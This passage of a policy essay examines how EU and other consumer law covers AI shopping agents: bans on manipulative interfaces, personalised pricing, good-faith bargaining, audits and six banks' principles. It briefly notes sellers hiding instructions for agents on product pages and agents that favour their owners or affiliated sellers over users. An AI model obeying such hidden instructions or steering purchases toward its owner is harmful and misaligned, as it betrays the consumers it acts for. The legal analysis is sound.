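The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. As William Fry points out, the proposal doesn't mention sellers who manipulate the consumer's agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. The general rules might apply if the agent's decision counts as the consumer's. This trick came second in value claimed at the MIT competition, so it would be odd for a law about buying agents to leave its legality unclear.

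The ban on personalised prices is narrow, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. It applies only if the price would probably harm the buyer and the trader can be fairly sure that the buyer is a child or a vulnerable adult. Ruth's need for a washing machine within the week would probably not make her vulnerable in this sense.

Under the proposal, sellers could not force shoppers to use an agent. inSüdthüringen's *Verbraucherschutz*, a German news report, adds that companies could not reserve discounts for purchases by agents. But sellers would not have to admit agents. *Consumer Agents* (2026), an American law review article, describes how established companies have used legal and technical barriers to defeat several tools that acted for consumers, including a digital bargain hunter. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's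 shopping agent, so that dispute is not over.

### No duty to seek joint gains

None of these laws creates a general duty to look for deals that benefit both sides. Even if the shop would accept €350 for Marta's sofa, its agent may hold out for €480 without disclosing the lower figure.

Consumer law mostly avoids judging prices. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms lets courts strike out one-sided terms in consumer contracts, but it exempts the price if the contract states it clearly. It also covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, which could cause trouble for people who use bargaining agents. If a customer's agent haggles over who pays for damage in transit, the shop might argue that the customer negotiated that term, so the directive does not cover it. The shop would have to prove this, and its argument would be weak if the shop's agent had merely offered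 a choice of standard clauses.

English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v. Miles* (1992), the House of Lords called such a duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". German law voids bargains in which one side exploits the other's predicament or inexperience to get something grossly out of proportion to what it gives. This rule reflects a concern similar to Wertheimer's about the lost hiker, but it still leaves an agent free to take almost all the surplus from an ordinary deal.

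A supplier bargaining with Walmart is a business, so consumer law doesn't protect it. The EU does protect weaker suppliers of farm and food products from larger buyers. It limits how late these buyers may pay and forbids them to retaliate against suppliers who exercise their rights. However, a supplier that refuses a new discount and then gets no further orders may find it hard to show retaliation.

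Consumer law imposes no general duty to seek joint gains, which is defensible for ordinary sales. A court would need to know what the deal was worth to each side to tell whether a better trade existed, and both sides would have an incentive to misreport this afterwards. The law can more easily require honesty, a real chance to cancel, and disclosure of who pays the agent.

### Audits, an off button and protection from self-dealing

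Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review, July 2026) that these rules share a deeper weakness, because consumer law assumes a person is reading the advertisement and thinking about the purchase. An agent that chooses for people could favour the company that owns it, and its bias would be harder to detect than a salesperson's.

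Their first remedy is a standard label for shopping agents, which independent auditors would verify. The label would disclose which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. The audits are more promising than the label, because labels did little to reduce sales of promoted books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. An auditor could send an agent the same request many times, vary which seller pays a commission, and measure whether the recommendation changes.

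They also want people to be able to take their preferences and purchase history to a competing agent, which would make it easier to leave one that serves its owner rather than its user. But Marta's history shows how much she tends to pay and when she gives in, so she would need to be careful about moving it to an agent run by a shop.

Their third proposal is an off button that disables automation for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as a gift or a boycott. Choosing a present yourself is part of what makes it a present, even if an agent would choose well. An agent that keeps buying what someone bought before may also prevent their tastes from changing. Marta could use such a button before the agent looks for a sofa, but it wouldn't cancel a deal the agent had already made with Jonas.

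Because the technology changes quickly, Bartholomew and Becher would have any such law expire after a set period unless legislators renewed it. This would clear away rules written for obsolete software, but it would also give companies a date to lobby towards and weaken consumers' rights, which could lapse through inaction. A compulsory review would serve the same purpose with less risk.

### What six banks propose

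On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published voluntary principles for purchases made through AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes the banks as saying that consumers don't know what protection they have or whom to turn to when a purchase goes wrong. In PYMNTS's own research, only 24 per cent of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

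InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a Greek report, describes five principles that six banks have proposed for safe purchases through AI agents. The principles cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability between different companies' systems. The banks want agents to disclose whom they act for, how they decide and which options are sponsored. They warn that an agent might favour a product because it pays a higher commission or because recommending it uses less of the supplier's computing power.

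The banks want the party that introduced the risk or error into a transaction to be liable for it, which would fill a gap that the Digital Fairness Act leaves to national law. If Marta set a limit of €450 and her agent paid €480, the agent's supplier would owe her the €30 difference. If she had typed €540 by mistake, she would bear the loss. If the shop had hidden an instruction to the agent on its page, the shop would have to pay.

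Whoever settles such a case needs to know what Marta asked for. The banks therefore want an auditable record of the customer's instructions, identity and intent. A signed mandate of the kind Anthropic has explored could be part of that record, but her limit would have to stay hidden from sellers in later negotiations. The banks propose that each company see only the data it needs. In a dispute over €30, that might be the limit for that one purchase.

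The banks object to agents that steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection or force them to use a particular digital wallet. They have a commercial interest in objecting, because some of those methods compete with their cards. That doesn't make the objections wrong, since a customer who pays by card can often get a disputed charge reversed. But the principles are voluntary and have no timetable. According to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*, the banks' next step is a further paper on how to put them into practice.
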